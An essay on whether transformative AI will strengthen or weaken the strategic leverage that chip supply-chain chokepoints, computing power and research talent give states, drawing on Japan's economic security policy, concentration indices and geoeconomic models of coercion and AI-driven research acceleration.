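# How Transformative AI Could Change the Strategic Irreplaceability of Chips, Computing Power and Talent

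## What makes chips, computing power and researchers strategically important

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on inputs that few countries can produce. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them, electricity to run them, and people who know how to make them work together. One Dutch company builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and American companies design them and rent out much of the world's computing power. Governments already use these positions against one another by blocking sales. Whether the positions will get stronger or weaker as AI improves is an open question.

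Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doing most research work itself. An asset is irreplaceable to the extent that others would find it costly and slow to do without it or find a substitute, and this can change over time. One example is Japan's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in electronics, electric vehicles and weapons. China produced 97 per cent of the world's supply in 2010, when deliveries to Japan faltered after a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese coast guard vessel. Armstrong (2024), in *Economic Security in Japan*, doubts that Beijing meant this as coercion, since it had restricted exports before the collision. According to Armstrong, Japan cut its dependence on China from over 95 per cent to about 50 per cent within two years, but dependence later rose back above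 70 per cent because the Chinese material was cheap. Japan could replace much of its Chinese supply, but its buyers stopped paying more to do so once the scare had passed.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with very few suppliers and no good substitute at short notice. Leverage is the ability to change another state's decisions by threatening to withhold something, and it is greater when the buyer cannot easily switch. Akira Amari, the politician behind much of Japan's economic security policy, described the use of leverage in an interview, Amari (2021), *「戦略的自律性」と「戦略的不可欠性」の確立は急務*, as using economic means to make the other side swallow your demands. A chokepoint gives a state leverage only if the other side is buying. For this reason, an article from Keidanren (2022), the Japanese business federation, recommended keeping technology at home while selling China the products that contain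 it, so that China's dependence builds up. On that logic, a complete and permanent embargo would end the leverage.

### Where the language of indispensability comes from

The term "strategic irreplaceability" comes from Japan, but Americans were the first to worry about depending on Japanese technology. In 1980 a US congressional panel on the defence industry warned that rising imports of Japanese memory chips could become a problem, and by the late 1980s a series of American reports treated Japanese parts in US weapons as a military vulnerability. Murayama (2020), in *日本の技術経済安全保障政策* ("Japan's technology and economic security policy"), traces this history and notes that hardly anyone in Japan paid attention until the Gulf War of 1991. Even then, public debate went no further than pride in Japanese electronics or unease about arms exports. Japan took another three decades to develop a strategy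 based on other countries' dependence on its technology.

In April 2020, a study group at the think tank PHP Soken, whose members included Murayama, proposed that Japan seek positions that are hard to replace in fields other countries regard as vital. The group called this goal strategic indispensability, and the government put the term into its economic policy guidelines the same year. Murayama reasons from Japan's place between the United States and China. If both powers need something that only Japan supplies, both have a reason to cooperate with it, and Japan gains some strength to resist pressure from either.

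In December 2020, *Recommendations Toward Developing Japan's "Economic Security Strategy"* (2020), from Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party, paired strategic autonomy with strategic indispensability. It defines strategic autonomy as securing people's livelihoods and the normal working of the economy without depending excessively on other countries. Strategic indispensability means increasing the number of sectors in which the rest of the world cannot do without Japan. The Japan Times (2021) reported Amari's shorter version, in which autonomy is finding and fixing your own chokepoints and indispensability "means securing the chokepoints of others."

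The party's drafters also proposed judging a dependence by whether the country can stockpile the good, whether it can find a substitute in an emergency, and how many sources of supply there are. Most published figures about the chip industry cover only the number of sources. The drafters warned that any technology important today could be obsolete tomorrow, and that there would then be no sense in protecting it. They were commenting in 2020 on the general pace of innovation, but if AI comes to do most research, the risk of obsolescence becomes the main reason to doubt the whole strategy.

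Parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022. The opening article of the English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security through Integrated Implementation* (2022), sets up four systems, which cover the stable supply of critical products, essential infrastructure services, the development of critical technologies, and the secrecy of certain patent applications. The cabinet can designate a product as critical when people's survival, daily life or the economy depends on it and the country relies, or may come to rely, excessively on outside sources for it. This provision writes the goal of autonomy into law. Indispensability is harder to legislate, and Japan has pursued it mostly through subsidies. Armstrong links it to the Act's support for critical technologies, of which the government named 20 in October 2022, including AI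 and semiconductors. He counts 3.9 trillion yen (about $25.5 billion) in subsidies to the chip industry over the three years to April 2024.

The upper house passed a revision of the law on 10 June 2026, according to *経済安保法改定が成立/参院本会議 米追随、監視対象拡大の懸念* (2026) in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The plan that Yomiuri Shimbun described in February, in *Japanese Govt to Reduce Risks for Companies Investing in Overseas Projects Vital* (2026), would extend the list of critical products to services such as laying undersea cables and launching rockets.

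### One accelerator, from design software to data centre

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages behind such a chip using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market, so a single supplier gives 10,000 and four equal suppliers give 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

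| Stage | Who holds it | Share | Date of the figure | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% together | 2025 | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 2025 | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Leading-edge logic chips | Taiwan, chiefly TSMC | 92% | from a 2021 study | – | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, ahead of Samsung and Micron | about 57% | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
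| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | about 86% | 2025, analysts' estimate | – | – |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Nvidia's engineers lay out a chip's circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which chip companies use to design circuits and check that they will work before spending money on making them. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the design file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For the leading accelerators, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

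The foundry starts with wafers, which are polished discs of silicon, and five firms sell 90 per cent of them. It builds up the circuit layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Reports in December 2025 pointed to a Chinese prototype, but *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*, published by the Institute of Geoeconomics in May 2026, still treated those reports as unconfirmed.

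Taiwan's 92 per cent is the least reliable figure. Akimitsu lists it with the 2025 market data but takes it from work that Khan and colleagues published in 2021, so it cannot reflect any leading-edge factory that opened afterwards. It is safe to say that Taiwan dominates this stage, but its exact share in 2026 is uncertain.

A logic chip on its own would spend most of its time waiting for data. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Three firms make all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins memory and logic on a shared base, using a process it calls CoWoS. Because that is the company's own name for its process, TSMC's 90 per cent share probably depends partly on how the market is defined, but customers who want the leading accelerators have few alternatives. Akimitsu gives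 no concentration index for the accelerators themselves, but one firm's 86 per cent share alone puts it above 7,390.

The chips then go into servers and the servers into data centres, a stage at which market concentration falls below the antitrust threshold. Electricity holds builders back here. In the United States, a typical new generator waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008, and data centres used 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023.

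The stages of chip production depend on one another in sequence, so mastering one does not make a country self-sufficient. Japan supplied an estimated 56 per cent of the world's semiconductor materials and 32 per cent of semiconductor manufacturing equipment in 2022, according to figures Armstrong cites. Yet the Institute of Geoeconomics points out that the chip factories in Kumamoto and Hiroshima still have to send their wafers overseas for the final processing steps.

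The index also counts only the suppliers that exist today and does not measure how long a new one would take to appear. Akimitsu responds that he defined each market around a single step that users cannot work around, so a high score marks a real bottleneck. That is fair for a buyer who needs the part next month but less convincing over ten years. Gallium, a metal that some chips need in small amounts, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99 per cent of the primary supply (a 2025 estimate). ASML's machines score nearly the same, at 10,000, but are much harder to replace. ASML has no commercial rival, whereas gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which is common, and Akimitsu himself concludes that the concentration lies in processing plants that other countries could build.

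A shortage of a cheap input can stop production. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the price of gallium raises that cost by only a thousandth, but the chip cannot be made without it.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, though the effect of these restrictions is disputed. China has leverage of its own in refined minerals. It put gallium and germanium under export licensing in 2023, banned their sale to the United States in 2024, and tightened its controls on rare earths twice in 2025. Afterward, Washington allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator, and Beijing suspended its stricter rare-earth rules until November 2026. U.S. allies also face Chinese controls. According to a Brookings (2026) event on Japan, China introduced export controls aimed specifically at Japan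 this year.

### Researchers can leave

People are the third asset, and the statistics on them are far worse than those on chips and computing power. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) lists specialised labour among the requirements for training a frontier model. It also cites the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, which counts skills, alongside infrastructure and data, as a strategic leverage point. Akimitsu's index has no row for researchers. It is hard to see what such a row would measure, since a headcount counts an engineer who rescued a failing production line the same as a colleague who arrived last month.

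Much of what skilled researchers and engineers know is tacit knowledge, which they learned by practice and never wrote down. An experienced process engineer may recognise a fault from a pattern of defects that no manual describes. Someone who has trained many large models may know which odd-looking training runs to stop and which to let continue. A rival cannot get this knowledge by buying the machine or reading the published paper, but it can get much of it by hiring the people who have it.

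Researchers are harder to keep in a country than machines, because customs officers can stop a lithography machine at the port, while an engineer can travel and choose among employers. Exporting a machine removes it from the country, whereas an engineer who moves abroad and teaches new colleagues leaves the original firm with most of its skill but without its exclusivity. A strategy of indispensability relies on that exclusivity. Governments also cannot stockpile researchers, whose knowledge ages quickly when they are away from the work.

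According to the Stimson Center's *Defining Economic Security*, Japan treats the outflow of human resources as a security issue. A draft of the ruling party's 2020 proposal, which Jiji Press obtained before its release, asked for security clearances and stricter screening of foreign students and researchers (*22年に経済安保法制定を 自民提言案が判明*, 2020). Murayama found that, under that year's rules, foreigners who had lived in Japan for more than six months counted as residents, so the controls on passing sensitive technology to non-residents did not cover them. These rules and proposals concern who may enter Japan and what they may see, but do little about Japanese engineers who want to work abroad.

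### More precious, or easier to replace

Many people's first thought is that better AI would make these positions more valuable to the governments that hold them. If an AI system can do valuable work, including research, then every additional accelerator can run more of that work, and every company and ministry will want more of them. Demand was climbing steeply even before such systems existed. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. Factories and memory plants cannot grow that fast, so ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix would become more important without doing anything new, as would the governments that can tell them whom to supply.

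The opposite intuition is that sufficiently capable AI makes anything replaceable. A chokepoint exists because others have not yet worked out how to build the machine, manage with fewer or worse chips, or do what a scarce engineer does. Transformative AI would, by definition, be very good at solving such problems. Akimitsu remarks in passing that AI can change how easily users substitute the inputs it depends on, though he does not estimate by how much. On this view, if a country has spent trillions of yen on becoming indispensable, that investment would soon lose its value.

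Orders for lithography machines rise as soon as customers want more chips, but a substitute for those machines has to be developed in the laboratory, put into production and then go through a long period of fixing faults. AI may speed up some of those steps far more than others. The position of a company that holds a chokepoint might therefore strengthen for several years and then weaken quickly, and the company would have little way of knowing in advance when that would happen.

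## How to measure the leverage that an irreplaceable input gives

Market share alone is a poor guide to leverage, because a supplier can dominate a market that its buyers could easily leave. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which Akimitsu applied to the stages of the accelerator supply chain, has the same weakness. Albert Hirschman devised the index to study leverage between countries, and in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) he used it to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Economists later adopted it to study competition between companies.

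Hirschman wanted to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. He argued that trade can give one country power over another because, although both gain, they can gain very unequally. This challenged a common view that trade is politically harmless because both sides enter it freely and benefit. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) starts its account of power from Hirschman's argument. Suppose a small country sells most of its grain to a large neighbour that could buy grain anywhere. If the trade stops, the small country's farmers face ruin, while the neighbour buys elsewhere. Both governments know this, so the neighbour can ask for something in return for continuing to trade.

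The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied the idea to modern networks such as payment systems in 2019. A state with legal authority over a central point in a network can deny its rivals access, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information on whatever passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Economists have since worked out how to quantify the denial of access.

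### When a threat works

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) argues that a threat to cut off an input works when the target would lose more from the cutoff than from complying. If a cutoff would cost a country $10 billion, a demand that costs it $8 billion should succeed and one that costs it $12 billion should fail. The loss from a cutoff therefore limits what the holder of the input can demand, whether that is money, a vote at the United Nations or a ban on sales to a third country.

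A holder of several inputs can threaten to withdraw them all at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows that a dominant power does best to link as many relationships as it can, such as access to the dollar-based financial system and to semiconductors. A country with one chokepoint, such as the Netherlands in its negotiations over ASML, has less to combine.

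### What a cutoff costs the buyer

Suppose a company buys accelerators from several countries, and one of them threatens to stop selling. Let b be the share of the company's total costs spent on accelerators, and s the share of its accelerator spending that goes to the threatening country. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily one supplier's accelerators replace another's. At e = 3, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's price relative to the others reduces relative purchases from that supplier by about 3 per cent.

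Economists usually describe such a buyer with a constant-elasticity production function, which combines the suppliers' products into one bundle and keeps e the same whatever the mix. The price of a unit of the bundle, P, has a convenient property. P raised to the power 1 − e is a sum with one term per supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of the buyer's spending. A cutoff deletes the holder's term and leaves 1 − s of the sum. Since e is above 1, the power 1 − e is negative, so a smaller sum means a higher price:

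new P ÷ old P = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(e − 1))

Accelerators account for only a fraction b of the company's costs. If the company keeps spending that fraction on them whatever they cost, and all other prices stay fixed, its unit cost rises by the same factor raised to the power b. Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the working formula:

log rise in unit cost = b/(e − 1) × ln(1/(1 − s))

With b = 0.10, e = 3 and s = 0.95, the effective price of accelerators rises by a factor of the square root of 20, or about 4.5. Since accelerators make up a tenth of costs, the company's unit cost rises by about 16 per cent. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative and do not come from chip market data.

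| Case | b | s | e | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.95 | 3 | 16% |
| Rival suppliers grow from 5% to 15% of supply | 0.10 | 0.85 | 3 | 10% |
| AI triples the importance of accelerators | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3 | 57% |
| AI also makes them easier to replace | 0.30 | 0.95 | 7 | 16% |

The importance of the input, b, and the ease of replacing it, e, affect leverage only through the ratio b/(e − 1). Tripling b triples the ratio, but raising e from 3 to 7 then returns it to its original value, because e − 1 also triples. Even if AI makes chips far more valuable, the countries that control them may therefore not gain leverage, because chips may also become easier to replace.

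*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) derives a related, more general formula for whole countries, in which buyers can also switch between foreign and domestic suppliers. If buyers divide their spending between home and abroad in fixed proportions, it equals the formula above, added up over sectors and multiplied by β/(1 − β). Here b is a sector's share of the country's spending times the fraction of that spending that goes abroad, and β measures returns to scale. The multiplier appears because the paper's formula is for lost profit instead of higher cost, and it equals 4 at the paper's value of β, 0.8. A 16 per cent rise in unit cost would then reduce profits by about 45 per cent. Since profits are roughly a fifth of income in the model, national income would fall by about 9 per cent.

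The answer depends heavily on what the buyer can use in place of accelerators. The simplest formula in the 2025 paper by Clayton and colleagues puts all inputs in a single bundle, which amounts to assuming that a buyer can replace accelerators with any other input as easily as with another supplier's accelerators. With the starting numbers in the table, this formula gives a cost rise of only about 5 per cent.

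### Why a small rival matters so much

Leverage falls fastest when a rival first appears. With b = 0.10 and e = 3, a holder with 99 per cent of supply can raise the buyer's unit cost by about 26 per cent. That increase drops to 12 per cent if rivals grow to 10 per cent of supply, and to 8 per cent if they reach 20 per cent. The rivals gain little leverage themselves, since a supplier with a tenth of the market could raise the buyer's cost by only about half of one per cent if it made a threat of its own.

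Clayton and colleagues apply this to payment systems, where American officials often take comfort in China's tiny share. They argue that the United States would lose far more power as a Chinese alternative grew from 1 to 10 per cent than from later gains of the same size. They also argue that a supplier with a 10 per cent share is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. The formula supports the first claim, since the log cost of a cutoff halves as the rival's share grows from 1 to 10 per cent. It falls by another 30 per cent as the share grows from 10 to 20 per cent, a considerable drop but not the "enormous loss of power" they describe for that step.

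Their second claim is less secure for AI. If accelerators made up 30 per cent of a buyer's costs, a holder facing rivals with a tenth of supply could still raise the buyer's total costs by 41 per cent. To cancel the tripling of b in the table with e unchanged, rivals would have to grow from 5 to 37 per cent of supply. The argument also assumes that the small rival can serve every buyer who turns to it at the old price. That is reasonable for a payment system, where one more message costs almost nothing, but not for a chip factory already running at full capacity.

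Clayton and colleagues use the example of Russia, which began building its own financial messaging system after Western sanctions in 2014. In their preferred data, the share of Russia's imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from about 93 to 84 per cent, and these countries' financial power over Russia roughly halved. In the simplified formula, the fall in share alone would reduce that power by only about a third. The rest would have to come from Russia's lower overall spending on foreign financial services, which the paper also mentions. One alternative dataset shows the share nearly stable, and Clayton and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Their June 2026 magazine article omits this caution and links Russia's preparations directly to the somewhat muted effect of the sanctions after 2022.

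A country that fears a cutoff can gain much security by moving a small part of its purchases, provided it picks the right input. Whoever controls the input has a reason to prevent this. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant power wants to keep its product cheap and widely used so that alternatives stay weak, which is close to what Keidanren recommended for Japanese products in China. They also find that a power can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because buyers then see less reason to pay for an alternative. But the formula leaves out the cost of creating that alternative. Sending some payments through a second network is a much smaller undertaking than building a lithography machine that competes with ASML's.

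### Four things AI can change

**The importance of the input.** If AI takes over more of the economy's work, buyers will spend a larger share of their budgets on accelerators and data centres, and b will rise. But leverage does not require a large b. In the averages that Clayton and colleagues use, countries devote 5 per cent of spending to financial services and buy 17 per cent of those services abroad. Foreign finance therefore makes up less than 1 per cent of total spending, yet it is an important source of American power.

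Finance gives so much power because it is hard to replace. The paper sets the elasticity at 1.78 for finance and 6 for all other goods and services. On average, a dollar that a country spends on finance from the United States and its allies adds about 13 times as much to their power as a dollar it spends on their other products. If the elasticity for finance rose to 3 or more, much of this power would disappear. AI could likewise reduce the power that chips give if it made software easy to move between different suppliers' accelerators.

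Estimates of e are very uncertain even for ordinary goods, and an industry average can hide the product that matters. Mertens points out in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* that one of a company's products may be a powerful chokepoint while buyers can easily replace the others. He traces chokepoints to network effects, technological advantages, raw materials found in few places, and cases where a single buyer dominates.

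**The time a replacement takes.** A buyer who needs five years to replace a supplier is in a much weaker position than one who needs five months, even if their eventual substitutes are equally good. Besides market share, Marciniak counts switching costs, inventories, the time to build new capacity and the time customers take to approve a new supplier's product as sources of chokepoint power. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks (2025)*, the target has to absorb the disruption in the short run, but over longer periods it can reallocate production and find new sources, which reduces the aggressor's power. The working formula has no term for time, so it describes the buyer after it has adjusted and omits the months when the disruption hurts it most.

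A country that stops selling an irreplaceable input loses revenue too, and a target that expects it to back down may ignore the threat. Clayton and colleagues note that a power with many targets has a reason to carry out a threat even at a loss, because the others will then believe the next one. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) defines power as the capacity to harm another country more than oneself by ending trade, so its definition counts the losses on both sides.

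One study simulated 3,160 trade cutoffs, one for every pair of 80 economies, using a table of sales among 50 industries in each country. Buyers and sellers could redirect part of their trade to existing partners, but prices stayed fixed and inputs were hard to substitute for one another. In the median pair, one country lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 per cent or less. The United States was in a stronger position than all its partners, and China was in a stronger position than all except the United States.

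Economic size explains most of these results, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. The trade balance explains almost nothing. The estimates fit Hirschman's argument about large and small countries well, but they cannot show how much leverage a small country gets from one irreplaceable machine. They rely on a table of 50 industries, which does not separate EUV machines from other machinery, and they assume that all trade stops at once instead of trade in a single product.

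AI could raise or lower the holder's loss from withholding the input. When customers are already waiting for every accelerator, a seller that turns one buyer away soon finds another. But retaliation would hurt the holder more if its AI industry had come to depend on refined minerals from the country it was threatening.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares the buyer's costs before and after a cutoff, with everything else unchanged. It leaves out the years the buyer spends looking for a substitute, and the money a government might put into domestic factories once it anticipated the threat. AI could change both b and e during those years, so a calculation made today might be badly out of date by the time a substitute was ready.

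The formula assumes fixed prices, so it would underestimate the cost to China of losing its main chip supplier. China buys so many chips that its orders would push up the remaining suppliers' prices. Fixed prices are a fair assumption for a small country whose purchases hardly affect the market.

The formula also understates the effect of losing cheap but essential inputs such as gallium. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, one country supplies 99 per cent of it and e = 3, the formula implies that losing that country's supply would raise the chip's cost by only about 0.2 per cent. The estimate is so low because the formula assumes that the manufacturer can use less gallium and more of other inputs.

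These measures are difficult to test because when a threat succeeds, the target gives in and the goods keep moving, which leaves little trace in trade statistics. Clayton and colleagues tried to get round this by using language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of pressure. Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by increasing their research spending at home, and Western firms mostly reported that they had complied with demands to sell less to China. This is useful evidence that threats change behaviour, but executives choose what to tell investors and may prefer to keep quiet about a concession.

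The formula also omits military force, which Clayton and colleagues deliberately set aside to concentrate on economic pressure. According to *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness (2026)*, the usual economic measures can therefore mislead defence planners. A large trade flow may matter little to an army if substitutes are available, while a small one can be critical if it contains a certified component that no one else can supply soon. A country might spend almost nothing on the specialised chips in its missiles, and the formula would assign their supplier almost no leverage.

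## How AI that does research raises the value of computing power

In the working formula for leverage, a supplier gains power as its product takes up more of the buyer's costs. Accelerators could take up far more of them once AI systems do skilled work, because a country that buys chips would then be buying labour. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that wealth and population used to determine a state's influence, but that a large group of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce and so turns capital into labour. Power would then depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. The paper compares chips to uranium, which gave the states that secured it a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, an export ban on accelerators reduces the labour available to a rival's economy.

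### Counting the workers that chips can run

The size of an AI workforce follows from a simple division:

AI workers = computing power used to run AI ÷ computing power each worker needs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a fuller version that multiplies computing power by the quality of the algorithms, since better software gets more work out of the same chip, and adds the human workforce to the result. If two states have equally good software, a tenfold gap in chips gives a tenfold gap in AI labour.

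Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, tried a calculation of this kind in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). It compared the number of tokens (word fragments that language models read and write) that AI systems process in a day with the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. It estimated about 7 million digital workers, although its summary of the piece put the potential workforce in the tens of millions. Both figures cover only the tasks that AI could already do.

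A headcount also treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the United States at about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China at 15 per cent and the European Union at 5 per cent. The American lead over China is therefore about five to one in chips, but it may be quite different in research labour. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI companies, so much of it is used for something other than frontier research.

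### Two states with unequal computing power

Suppose state A has ten times the computing power of state B, so A can run a million AI researchers and B can run 100,000. If research output grows in proportion to effort, A discovers ten times as much as B in a year. If output grows with the square root of effort, because teams working in parallel duplicate one another's work, A discovers about 3.2 times as much.

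Output here means the pace of progress. With the square root, B takes 3.2 times as long as A to reach any given level of technology. After three years, B would be where A was after a little under one year. Ideas may get harder to find as the technology advances, but this does not change the ratio, because both states have to make the same discoveries. The ratio holds only if B learns nothing from A. Epoch AI points out that in practice researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct other companies' methods from public information.

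Both states also have people, which narrows the gap. The table adds 100,000 human researchers to each side.

| Who does the research | A's effort relative to B's | A's output relative to B's, with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all of it | 10 | 3.2 |
| AI and people can each do every task | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| AI can do only half of the tasks | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The last row uses Tadepalli's model, which divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do while people have to do the rest. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, so rapid progress on some tasks only partly makes up for slow progress on others. When AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited chips would raise a country's research effort to only about six times what its people could do alone. When AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times.

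This is the strongest reason to expect AI to entrench the chokepoints in chip production. A always had ten times as many chips as B, but the advantage its chips give it grows as AI learns to do more of the research.

### Research needs chips twice

Much of AI research is experimentation. A researcher thinks of a possible improvement to training, then trains models with and without it and compares them. An AI that does this research therefore needs chips to run on (running a trained model is called inference) and more chips for its experiments.

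*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario from 2025, projects that a leading company would devote 35 per cent of its compute to experiments in 2027. By the end of that year, the company could use just 6 per cent to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. These projections come from one group, but they show how AI researchers could be plentiful while the chips to test their ideas remained scarce.

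Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labour. Most said the main limit on faster progress was the time it takes to run experiments. One said experiments already had to wait for chips, so extra thinking would not speed things up enormously.

Running AI researchers also takes chips away from experiments. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a laboratory that is short of chips for experiments should run no AI researchers unless their ideas beat those of its best people. This seems too strict for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks its coding agents are worth giving up some experiments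 for, perhaps because well-written code lets the remaining experiments use less compute. The share may still be small, since OpenAI reported only its growth.

### Whether good researchers can make up for missing chips

How far a state with few chips can rely on talent instead depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the compute used for experiments. If this elasticity is above 1, more or better researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by designing small experiments that predict the results of large ones. If it is below 1, the shortage of experiments caps research progress however many researchers the state has.

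Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they measured how far the companies shifted from staff to chips in response. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they obtained an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power are good substitutes.

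They then assumed that experiments are useful only if they are close in size to the newest models, so each useful experiment needs more compute as models grow. Counting these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

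Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it equalled a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The other estimate, 2.58, falls to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020, with a margin of error wide enough to include values below 1. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, even though 0.89 is below the critical threshold of 1.

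No later estimate has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, which they admit would be expensive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI researchers who knew of no good estimate and looked to other industries instead. They consider the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing, about 0.7, low enough for a software-only acceleration to fizzle out. Tadepalli's 0.61 does not help, because he took it from an existing model of AI automation and left experiment compute out of his own model.

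The next table shows state B's research effort as a percentage of A's for each value, assuming B has a tenth of A's experiment compute and tries to build models as large as A's. As a simplification, the table gives researchers and experiments equal weight.

| Elasticity | Basis | B has as many researchers as A | B has ten times as many | B has unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, all compute counts | 46% | 354% | no ceiling |
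| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 24% | 37% | 50% |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, only near-frontier experiments count | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers is 2.58, B could overtake A by hiring enough people, and export controls on chips would not delay B for long. If it is 0, hiring more engineers would not help B. B could get around this limit by building smaller models, which need smaller experiments, but those models would be weaker.

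B's additional researchers would also have to be human, because B cannot run ten times as many AI researchers as A on a tenth of the chips, and any it ran would take chips away from experiments. Once AI does all the research, A has ten times as many chips as B for both running AI researchers and doing experiments, so its research effort is ten times B's whatever the elasticity. A high elasticity therefore protects a country with few chips and many engineers only until AI can do the engineers' work.

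### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI that improves AI research could set off a feedback loop, in which better models find better algorithms, which in turn produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without adding people or chips. They doubt that this is happening yet.

Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

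- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- The response of capabilities to better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The response of research effort to capabilities is how much one more index point adds to research effort. Almost no direct evidence exists for it.

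For the product to exceed 1, each index point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

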